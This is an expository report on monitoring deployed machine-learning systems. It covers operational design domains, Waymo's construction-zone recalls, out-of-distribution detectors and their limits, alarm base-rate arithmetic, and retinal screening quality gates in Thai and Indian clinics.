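Some checks are easy to automate. The standard file format for medical images has fields for the patient's age and the model of the machine, so a short program could withhold the tool's score for a 16-year-old or an unlisted machine. Checking brightness takes a little more work. But a single X-ray file doesn't contain the prevalence of tuberculosis in the district or what staff do with flagged patients, so the monitor needs another source for this information or a person who enters it.

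Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, reviewed 94 studies of how monitoring uses such outside information. They give the example of a website where visits by younger users suddenly drop. The cause could be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, which is harmless, or a competitor's sale, which calls for retraining the model. It could also be a fault in the data pipeline. An engineer can't tell which from the visit figures alone. Likewise, if the share of flagged patients at the clinic halves in a week, the clinic may have moved to a healthier village or someone may have changed a setting on the machine. Staff could often find the cause in a dated logbook of sites, repairs and settings. Leest and colleagues found that even companies with specialist engineers often keep this kind of knowledge in chat messages and personal notes.

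### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

A monitor also can't help with a condition it fails to recognize. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported incidents at construction zones to regulators in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

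Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on June 25. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones, which reduces its reliance on what the car can detect.

The fixes were not enough. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

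MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that, to return to the freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations "within their operational design domain" (ODD). So the regulator counts construction zones as part of the domain. Someone who compared a Californian freeway with the permitted conditions would have correctly marked it "inside", and the cars would still have driven into the cones. An entry in an ODD records that the developers intended the system to cope with a condition, and test results are needed to show whether it does.

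Excluding construction zones from the ODD would not have solved this either, since a car that doesn't recognize a construction zone can't stay out of it. The regulator's restriction applies to all freeways, which a car can identify from a map. It rules out many trips that would have been safe, but it is enforceable. Similarly, an operator can only exclude cases that staff can recognize. A nurse can't follow the instruction "Do not use on patients with early disease", because early disease is what the tool is there to find, but can follow the cruder "Do not use on patients without a cough".

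Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and Potter notes that the company claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. Both points are relevant to the cars' overall safety. But an average over all of a company's driving can hide poor performance in a rare condition such as a construction zone, and a construction crew is exposed only to the driving there.

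### Permitted separately, never tested together

An ODD lists its attributes one by one, but a system encounters them in combination. Ten attributes with three levels each, such as low, medium and high, have 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. A test on 300 patients, the median in the FDA summaries that gave a sample size, could include at most 300 of these combinations, or about 0.5%.

Two recent NTSB and NHTSA cases seem to involve combinations of conditions. In both Ford crashes, the car was approaching a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. None of these conditions is unusual for a driver, but the NTSB judged that together they were probably more than the collision avoidance systems of the time could handle. In Philadelphia, the car was traveling at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB thought that at 45 mph those systems would have been more likely to warn the driver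 sooner or make the crash less severe.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another Waymo recall. On higher-speed roads, a car that detected a flooded lane might slow down but not stop, even if the water was too deep to cross. Narrowing the ODD is often the quickest repair. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on where and when the cars could run, according to a letter from NHTSA.

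The same thing could happen with the invented tool. Suppose its developers test the portable machine at a factory where every worker is under 60. Sensitivity there is 90%, so they add the portable machine to the permitted list. Patients over 60 are already on the list because the hospital test included many of them. But no one over 60 has ever been X-rayed on the portable machine, and sensitivity for that group turns out to be 74%. If 40% of the clinic's tuberculosis patients are over 60, overall sensitivity is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 74% = 83.6%. That is below the required 85%, even though the clinic meets every condition in the ODD.

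Testing all 59,049 combinations is infeasible but probably unnecessary, because many failures need only two conditions to coincide. Pairwise testing, as software engineers call it, covers every combination of levels for each pair of attributes. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, which makes 405. Each test case sets all ten attributes and so covers 45 of the 405. At least nine cases are necessary, and known designs cover all 405 with about fifteen.

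Pairwise testing saves less work for a trained model than it seems to. Testing one patient in each of fifteen settings would give almost no information about sensitivity. Measuring it might take 50 people with tuberculosis in each setting, or 750 in all, and a clinic can't find patients on demand to fit each setting. Pairwise testing would also miss the Ford crashes if the system failed only when all three conditions were present.

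Developers can reduce the problem further by explaining why some attributes don't interact, or by writing joint limits, such as "portable machine only for patients under 60". An operator can help by asking about the combinations that are common at the new site, which are usually few. At the clinic, the operator would ask whether the test included older people on the portable machine, and the developers could answer from their records in minutes.

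### Human descriptions and the model's own limits

Ryan and McDermid raise a more basic objection in a position paper for SAFECOMP 2024. People write ODDs in terms that matter to people, such as fog, rain and road layout. A model receives arrays of numbers, and the inputs it handles badly may not match any of those terms. It may work well in fog but have serious trouble with something no driver would notice. In their example, an image recognition model labeled a piece of street art on a building as a bus.

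If they are right, adding more detail to the ODD, or more training data, will at best close a few more gaps. They think it may even do harm by creating false confidence. They would rather examine the trained model to find the domain where it actually works, then design safeguards around the gaps. They would retrain the model only if a gap is dangerous and no other safeguard deals with it better.

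The paper contains no experiment, and its authors say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. Someone would also have to translate the results back into language a safety engineer could use. Still, the objection is hard to dismiss for X-rays, because two machines may produce images that look identical to a nurse but differ in how the manufacturer's software sharpens edges, and no ordinary ODD would specify edge sharpening.

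The objection mainly weakens an "inside" result, so the comparison is better at ruling a site out than at approving one. An "outside" result keeps most of its value because it rests on a lack of evidence, not on a theory of how the model processes its inputs. If nobody has tested the tool on teenagers, the sensitivity figure doesn't cover them, wherever the model's internal boundaries lie.

One option is to bring the written description closer to the model's input, as Cappi and colleagues did with runway images. Another is to derive the operational design domain (ODD) from data, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* does. Broadly, the paper treats each recorded case as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. A region counts as inside the ODD if it contains many points and outside if it is empty.

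This automatically excludes some untested combinations. In the factory example, the data would form one cluster of patients of all ages on fixed machines and another of younger patients on the portable one. Older patients on the portable machine would fall between the clusters, so the derived ODD would exclude them, although the line-by-line version includes them.

It doesn't fully answer Ryan and McDermid, because people still choose which attributes to record. If nobody records how the machine sharpens edges, that difference is missing from the data too. The model also isn't necessarily accurate in a region with plenty of data. Dario and colleagues cite work by Guerin and others showing that a model can fail on inputs that resemble its training data and succeed on some that don't.

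A boundary that curves through ten dimensions would also be harder for operators to check and explain. A nurse can check "adult, standing, fixed machine" in a few seconds and explain the result to a patient, but would need a program to determine which side of the curved boundary a patient is on.

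## How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work and what they miss

Developers use an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to catch some of the differences that an operational design domain (ODD) leaves out, such as how a machine sharpens edges. The detector scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score is too high. Many such detectors can be added to a finished model without retraining it. The score doesn't measure whether the tool's answer is right, but an operator who sees only whether there was an alarm may take the lack of one as a sign that it is.

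### From an image to a score

A neural network turns an image into an answer through several layers of arithmetic. The second-to-last layer produces the image's features, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that the model uses to tell its classes apart. The last layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit. An X-ray tool with two classes, tuberculosis and no tuberculosis, has two logits. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If f_k(x) is the logit of class k for image x, the probability of that class is

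p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

The simplest detector flags an input as possibly unfamiliar when its highest class probability, max_k p_k(x), is low. An X-ray that the tool gives a 98% probability of tuberculosis would probably pass, while one given 55% might raise an alarm.

The energy score uses the logits directly:

E(x) = −T × log Σ_k exp(f_k(x) / T).

Here log is the natural logarithm, and T is a setting that developers often leave at 1. Higher energy means a less familiar image. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, while energy also depends on their size. Suppose one X-ray has logits of 6 and 2, and another has 1 and −3. Both gaps are 4, so both X-rays have a highest class probability of 98.2%. With T = 1, their energies are about −6.0 and −1.0, so the energy detector would rate the second X-ray as less familiar.

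The Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and works on the features. From the training images, developers calculate the average features μ_c of each class c. They also calculate a covariance matrix S, which records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. For a new image with features z(x), the score is

M(x) = min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c).

This score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured relative to the normal variation in each direction. When features vary independently, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score if the feature's standard deviation among the training images is 1, but only 0.25 if it is 10.

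A nearest-neighbor detector stores the features of the training images and measures how far a new image is from, say, the tenth-closest of them. This helps when the features of a class form an irregular shape. If the tuberculosis images form one cluster for each X-ray machine, an image in the gap between clusters may be close to the class average but far from every stored image.

### From a score to an alarm

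To set the threshold, developers usually score familiar images held back from training and choose the value that lets 95% of them pass. About one familiar image in twenty therefore raises an alarm. At the invented clinic, which sees 40 patients a day, that would be about two alarms a day even if every X-ray were familiar. The 95% figure is a convention for comparing detectors and isn't based on how much harm a missed case would do. The share of alarms that are genuine depends partly on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

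Researchers report two main measures of detector performance. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. The false positive rate at 95% (FPR95) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. "Positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input the detector misses, and a lower FPR95 is better.

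An AUROC can make a detector seem better than it will be in use. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow two bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 80%, the detector misses about 67% of the unfamiliar images at the usual threshold. Lowering the threshold so that only 80% of familiar images pass reduces the misses to about 36%, but the clinic then gets eight alarms a day on familiar X-rays.

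### An early test on medical models

*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) tested three kinds of detector on medical models. One model sorted images of skin into seven types of lesion. Its accuracy was 92% on images from its own dataset and 74% on another collection of skin lesions. It also labeled every photograph of a face a vascular lesion, since it could only output one of its seven labels. The accuracy of a model for lung sounds fell from 78.5% to 2.1% on recordings from a different source.

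At the usual threshold, the Mahalanobis detector flagged all of the face photographs and 99.8% of a set of pictures of airplanes, cats and other everyday subjects. The model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on the second skin collection, but the detector flagged only 10% of those images, not much more than the 5% of familiar images it flags by design.

Results on the other closely related datasets varied. The same detector flagged 46% of the new lung recordings and 98% of the movement data from healthy people imitating Parkinson's disease. The energy detector flagged none of the faces, although its AUROC on them was 80%. This is possible if the faces scored as more unusual than most skin images but less unusual than the top 5% of them.

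A nurse can recognize a face without software, though the alarm might help someone using a skin app at home. Images from a new clinic are more like those in the second skin collection, which show the same disease in the same kind of image but come from a different source.

### Inputs that are only slightly unfamiliar

Benchmarks divide unfamiliar inputs into far inputs, which plainly differ from the training data, and near inputs, which resemble it. For a model trained on brain scans, a heart scan is far, and a brain scan showing a disease absent from the training data is near.

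*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on microscope images of tumor cells, video frames from gallbladder surgery and brain scans. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested 18 on models that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The table shows how well the four detectors explained above did on near inputs. The photograph results come from one model, ViT-B/16, and the medical results are averages over the three kinds of image.

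| Detector | Photographs: AUROC | Photographs: near inputs missed | Medical images: AUROC | Medical images: near inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 74% | 82% | 53% | 92% |
| Energy | 62% | 93% | 49% | 92% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 79% | 66% | 79% | 51% |
| Nearest neighbors | 74% | 71% | 72% | 63% |

On medical images, the two detectors that use the model's outputs did about as well as random guessing. One reason is that a model can give higher probabilities to its labels for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. Gutbrod and colleagues found that when the surgery model labeled an instrument a "grasper", it gave that label an average probability of 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from robotic surgery on pigs.

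More recent detectors do somewhat better on photographs. Shin and Kim argue that near inputs are hard to detect because they activate the features typical of their assigned class much as familiar inputs do, while far inputs mostly fail to activate them. Their method measures how unusual an image is in the features that matter most for its assigned class, and adds the result to an existing detector's score. This improved the AUROC on near inputs for all 18 detectors on all seven models they tried. But on the three models they tested in most detail, the best AUROC on near inputs was only 81.6%, and every version missed more than 60% of near inputs. The lowest miss rate on far inputs was about 19%.

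A detector's rank on one model is also a poor guide to its performance on another. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on near photographs was 79% with ViT-B/16 but 55% with an older model, ResNet-50. ASH, a detector that modifies a network's features before scoring them, had an AUROC of 96% on far inputs with ResNet-50 and 45% with a third model, Swin-T. Gutbrod and colleagues also found that rankings on natural photographs don't predict rankings on medical images. An operator should therefore ask for results from the combination of detector and model it will use, tested on images like those at the new site.

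### Detecting the machine and missing the problem

One detector in the medical benchmark seems to be an exception. It combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network and averaged an AUROC of 96% on near inputs. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this figure may mislead. The early layers respond to edges and colors, so the detector mostly picks up changes in scanners and staining. Its performance fell sharply on tumor images that came from the same scanner and institution as the training data but showed a different type of cancer. They also tuned the method on examples of unfamiliar images, which a developer may not have.

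Detecting that an X-ray came from a different machine can be fairly easy. *AdverX-Ray* (2025) describes a detector that distinguishes X-rays from different manufacturers' machines with an average AUROC of about 96%. At the invented clinic, such a detector might raise an alarm for nearly every patient. The staff already know that the machine is different, and the alarms wouldn't show whether the tool can still find tuberculosis.

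Smaller differences may matter more and be harder to notice. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) trained models to recognize three findings on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on images from Stanford and other sources. They grouped the images by how their signal was divided between coarse and fine detail. The models' AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups, in some cases nearly twice as much. This gives some support to Ryan and McDermid's worry that a model's weak spots may not match anything a person would write in an ODD.

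Images with rare profiles often gave worse results, but for two of the findings in a Spanish collection they gave better ones. Some of this may be chance, because the rare profiles came from clusters of fewer than ten images each. Still, an unusual image isn't necessarily harder for the model.

How well a detector works also depends on the model's task. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict cancer patients' survival and found that mainstream detectors, which were designed for classification, can fail when scanner settings change.

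### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these detectors measure the wrong quantities, so better scoring formulas won't solve the problem. A feature-based detector measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. A detector based on class probabilities measures how uncertain the model is about the label. Neither measures the probability that the image came from a different distribution.

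Researchers trained a model to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. A model can tell a cat from a truck without any feature that tells a cat from a dog. The features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 54%.

A better distance measure can't recover information that the features don't contain. To estimate how much information was missing, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage a real detector doesn't have. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate the harder sets, and more than 5% error remained with the largest model they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data.

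Detectors can also flag familiar images as unfamiliar. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the model splits its probability between more than one correct label. On these photographs, detectors that use the model's outputs could barely distinguish familiar from unfamiliar, with an AUROC of around 60%. Similarly, an X-ray that is borderline between healthy and ill might set off an alarm at the clinic even if the training data contained hundreds like it.

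One proposed fix is to train the model on unfamiliar images so that it gives them uncertain answers. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, this reduced accuracy by over 10% on images that had changed in appearance but still had the same correct labels. An X-ray tool should give the same diagnosis whichever machine took the image, so developers train it to ignore differences between machines, but a detector that relies on the tool's features needs those differences to detect a new machine.

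Another approach is to train a separate model to estimate how common an image is among the familiar ones. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that image x is unfamiliar depends on both the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar) and how common unfamiliar images are overall. The training data give information only about the denominator. Two images may be equally rare among familiar X-rays even though one is far more common at the new site.

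### Looking for errors instead

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs could miss most of a tool's errors. If the tool keeps its hospital sensitivity and specificity, it makes 118 errors among 1,000 patients at the invented clinic, missing 4 people with tuberculosis and flagging 114 without it. If 100 of the X-rays are unfamiliar and the tool is wrong on 28 of them, the detector would miss the other 90 errors because they are on familiar X-rays.

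| Per 1,000 X-rays (invented) | Tool is right | Tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 810 | 90 |
| Unfamiliar | 72 | 28 |

The perfect detector would raise 100 alarms, 72 of them on X-rays that the tool read correctly. It would miss 90 of the tool's 118 errors. Unfamiliarity is still a useful warning in this example, because the error rate is 28% for unfamiliar X-rays and 10% for familiar ones.

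*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging a monitor by how well it discards wrong predictions, a task the paper calls out-of-model-scope detection and others call failure detection. In the paper's experiments, comparing monitors on how well they recognized unfamiliar inputs did not identify the best one for catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

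The two goals coincide for the face photographs because none of the seven skin-lesion labels is correct, so every answer is wrong. They differ when a correct answer is still available, as with an ordinary chest X-ray from a new machine. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that assuming such changes cause no failures is unrealistic in most applications.

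Detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs are often poor at finding errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which they generally did worse at this. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that elaborate scores have rarely beaten simple measures of confidence in careful comparisons, and that no score did best across all settings in a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift. The highest class probability is a strong baseline for finding errors, even though it did so badly on near medical images.

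The highest class probability can miss errors that a model makes confidently. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, note that some changes in an image's features barely affect this probability, so it can't reveal them. Most feature-based detectors add little because they largely measure information that the probability already contains. Shin and Kim's alternative uses the remaining feature information, and it matched or improved results in 382 of 385 comparisons under distribution shift. For chest X-rays, Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, report that methods based on confidence or unfamiliarity both struggle with subtle errors on images that resemble the training data.

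An operator wants to know whether to trust the system's answer, so detecting failures is a better goal than detecting unfamiliar inputs. But developers can only test a failure detector on cases where they know the correct answer, and those cases may all come from the original hospitals. A detector that catches most errors there may miss more of them at the clinic.

### What familiar examples alone can teach

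Some limits are mathematical. Developers can't collect examples of everything that might turn up, so a detector usually has to learn from familiar inputs alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when this is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable for a set of situations if a single algorithm, given enough training examples, can bring its expected error as close as desired to the lowest achievable error in each situation.

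"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that detection is not learnable in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Ruling out overlap isn't enough to make it learnable. The paper's proofs that detection can be learned need further conditions, such as unfamiliar images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. It concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

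Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful, showing that detection becomes learnable if there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector that accepts every input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest will then never accept an unfamiliar input. It may reject many familiar inputs at first, but fewer as more examples fill in the familiar region. If the size of that region is also limited, developers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough for a given error rate.

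This is almost a nearest-neighbor detector with its threshold set at τ. But someone has to know τ, and for near inputs the gap may be tiny or absent. An X-ray from a slightly different machine could be closer to a training image than two training images are to each other.

The impossibility results show that no detector can be guaranteed to work in every new place without assumptions about what is different there. They concern whole sets of possible situations, so they don't predict how a detector will do at one clinic. A manufacturer could still show by testing that its detector catches the problems that matter at that clinic.

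### The case for keeping detectors

These detectors can be useful even if much of this criticism is right, because they can catch gross mistakes while missing subtle ones. For example, someone may upload an image of the wrong body part or a badly processed file, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that software can catch some such mistakes very reliably.

Gutbrod and colleagues also respond to the argument that developers should make models robust to new conditions rather than detect those conditions. Medical training data are often scarce or inaccessible for privacy reasons, so a model that works well on every scanner may not be feasible. Detecting a scanner change may then be more useful than trying to make the model robust to it.

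Dario and colleagues treat detectors as one of several complementary checks. At the invented clinic, an ODD monitor would flag a teenager, an OOD detector might flag an adult with a rare implant, and a failure detector might flag an ordinary-looking X-ray that the tool is likely to get wrong. Combining the checks can catch problems that any one of them would miss, but it also adds false alarms.

This is a good case for having a detector, but it doesn't justify assuming that an input is familiar because the detector raised no alarm. There is also little evidence from real use. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 78 sources that presented an approach or tool for monitoring machine learning, including OOD detectors. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 were evaluated offline or in controlled settings, and only nine were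 evaluated in live use.

### When nobody outside knows the training data

Suppose a clinic replaces its specialized X-ray tool with a general-purpose model, and the developer hasn't disclosed the vast collection of text and images used to train it. It is then very hard to check whether a new X-ray is unlike the training data. The training data may include thousands of portable X-rays, for example, or none.

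Mistakes about what a model has seen can reverse a detector's test results. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 33% on a benchmark of documents, far worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The model had trained on the supposedly unfamiliar class, and documents from that class were also among the detector's familiar examples. An audit of 24 standard benchmark pairs suggested that the usual way of building benchmarks, from separate datasets, doesn't cause this error. But if a model's training data is undisclosed, testers can't look up which classes were in it.

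A detector can define "unfamiliar" by a list of labels. Models such as CLIP can compare an image with written descriptions, and the detector can raise an alarm when none fits well. If the list contained only dog breeds, an X-ray would count as unfamiliar even if the model had trained on many X-rays. Choosing a detector remains difficult because *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) finds that rankings of such detectors don't transfer.

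For an assurance argument, it may be more useful to compare new inputs with the cases developers used to test the system for its stated use than with the training data. Developers could store the features of the test X-rays and measure how far each new X-ray is from its nearest neighbors among them. An alarm would mean that the test evidence includes few similar X-rays, even if the training data included many. The model might still read the X-ray correctly, but the argument would give no reason to expect it. Like any nearest-neighbor detector, this one would have difficulty with near inputs.

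It is harder to apply to a model that writes free-text reports, since two correct reports may use different words, and a one-word difference may change the diagnosis. Naveed and colleagues report that monitors for such systems try to measure correctness and faithfulness to source material, among other things. They found that the evidence on monitoring generative AI comes mostly from vendors' claims and other material outside academic journals.

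## What alarms say about one case and about a whole site

An operator can use a detector's alarms to decide what to do with one patient's X-ray and to judge whether the tool suits the site. A single alarm is weak evidence for either purpose, but the number of alarms in a day or a week can be strong evidence about the site.

### One alarm

Suppose the invented clinic's tool has a detector that raises an alarm on 5% of familiar X-rays and 80% of unfamiliar ones. An alarm is true if the X-ray is unfamiliar. The share of alarms that are true depends on the base rate, which here is the share of all X-rays that are unfamiliar.

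| Per 1,000 X-rays (invented) | 2% unfamiliar | 30% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, with an alarm | 16 of 20 | 240 of 300 |
| Familiar, with an alarm | 49 of 980 | 35 of 700 |
| All alarms | 65 | 275 |
| Share of alarms that are true | about 25% | about 87% |
| Share of X-rays without an alarm that are unfamiliar | about 0.4% | about 8% |

If the detector catches a share c of unfamiliar X-rays and alarms on a share a of familiar ones, and the base rate is b, the share of alarms that are true is c × b / (c × b + a × (1 − b)). The calculation is easier in odds. With c at 80% and a at 5%, an alarm multiplies the odds that an X-ray is unfamiliar by 80 / 5 = 16, whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, an alarm raises the odds from 2:98 to 32:98, or a probability of about 25%.

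The nurse gets the same message in both columns. Even a true alarm doesn't mean that the tool misread the X-ray. At the lower base rate, sending every X-ray with an alarm to a radiologist would add two or three readings a day. That may be worth doing even though most of the alarms are false, provided that staff keep taking them seriously.

### A day's count

One alarm can't show the operator which column of the table the clinic is in, but a count can. If every X-ray is familiar, 40 patients produce 40 × 0.05 = 2 alarms on an average day. The probability of exactly k alarms is

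C(40, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(40 − k),

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients out of 40. Adding this up for k from 0 to 5 gives 98.6%, so six or more alarms occur on only about 1.4% of days. If 30% of X-rays are unfamiliar, the alarm rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 27.5%, or 11 alarms a day.

| Unfamiliar X-rays (invented) | Average alarms per day | Days with 6 or more alarms | Five-day weeks with 18 or more alarms |
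|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 2.6 | 4% | 10% |
| 10% | 5 | 38% | 95% |
| 30% | 11 | 98% | Nearly all |

A daily count of alarms would usually miss a site where 10% of X-rays are unfamiliar, but a weekly count would usually catch it. Over five days, the average number of extra alarms grows from 3 to 15, while the standard deviation of the count grows only by a factor of the square root of five, from about 1.4 to about 3.1.

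The 2% row shows why the baseline matters. The original hospitals also get some odd X-rays, so their overall alarm rate might be 6.5% instead of 5%. With a limit based on 5%, a site just like them would exceed it in one week out of ten. The operator should ask the developers for the alarm rate on all X-rays at the original hospitals.

The number of alarms also gives an estimate of the base rate, the share of X-rays that are unfamiliar. If a share q of all X-rays raises an alarm, the estimate is (q − a) / (c − a), where a is the share of familiar X-rays that raise an alarm and c is the share of unfamiliar ones that do. For 11 alarms among 40 patients, this is (0.275 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 30%. With so few patients, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Given this estimate, the operator can treat most of the individual alarms as true.

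This estimate assumes that the detector catches 80% of the clinic's unfamiliar X-rays. Park and colleagues' detector flagged only 10% of the images in a second collection of skin lesions. If the clinic's detector also flagged only 10%, then even if every X-ray were unfamiliar, it would raise an average of only four alarms a day, and six or more on about one day in five.

The calculation also assumes that alarms are independent and equally likely for every familiar X-ray. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) criticize a similar assumption about failures, that a machine learning component has one failure rate and independent trials. They argue that this is rarely adequate because performance depends strongly on context, so they keep separate estimates for situations such as rain at night. When they tried this on software that detects people and vehicles in road scenes, the separate estimates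 revealed weaknesses in particular situations that a single rate had hidden.

A clinic can do something similar by counting alarms separately for each machine and age group. Suppose a day has five alarms, below the limit of six, but four are among that day's eight teenagers. With a 5% alarm rate, four or more alarms among eight patients would happen on about one day in 2,700. Alarms can also cluster because of a simple fault, such as a dirty plate that spoils every image until someone cleans it. The count shows that something differs from the hospitals, but staff still have to find the cause.

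### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

A study of eye screening in Thailand gives an example of a high count. Google had developed software that finds diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. The software's quality gate rejected photographs that were too poor to read. Unlike an OOD detector, a quality gate measures faults such as blur instead of comparing the image with the training data. But a rejection, like an OOD alarm, leaves staff with a case for which they can't rely on the software.

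Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the software. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Thailand was interested in the software because the country had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, and a specialist's reading could take up to 10 weeks. The software could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

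The gate rejected more than a fifth of the photographs taken at the clinics. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set the gate to protect the model's accuracy, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, notes that lighting varied between clinics and that some photographs were blurred or had dark areas. Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, adds that clinics lacked suitable rooms for taking good photographs.

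Patients whose photographs the gate rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who couldn't easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs and were frustrated when the gate rejected one they believed showed no disease. Slow internet connections added to the delays. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, each photograph took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 in the first two hours.

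A nurse can retake one blurred photograph, but when the gate refuses one in five, the clinics' rooms and pace of work probably don't match the conditions the developers had in mind. Asking nurses to be more careful won't fix that. The refusals don't show that the model would have misread those photographs, though, and Beede reports that the software let nurses identify positive cases immediately and refer them sooner.

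During the study, the researchers changed what happened after a refusal. Eye specialists reviewed the photograph alongside the patient's records, and patients no longer automatically had to travel. Beede says this reduced unnecessary journeys, missed work and anxiety.

### Other studies of eye screening

Other studies of eye-screening software also report unreadable photographs, and safeguards such as repeated attempts and checks by specialists. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues screened 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, with regional specialists checking every image. The software's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. The program referred 31.5% of patients for disease, poor eyesight or unreadable photographs, so this figure doesn't give the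 refusal rate. In a commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), Yuan and Lee wrote that slow internet and problems with cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions.

Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined 4,537 photographs from 45 sites in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupil if all of them were unreadable. The software rated 947 photographs (20.9%) ungradable for retinopathy, while human graders rejected 596 (13.1%), so the graders could read at least 351 that the software rejected. The software rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. The developers had set a strict threshold for image quality so that the model would receive better images, and on the images it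 accepted, sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0%. Brant and colleagues note that each institution could in principle choose a different threshold.

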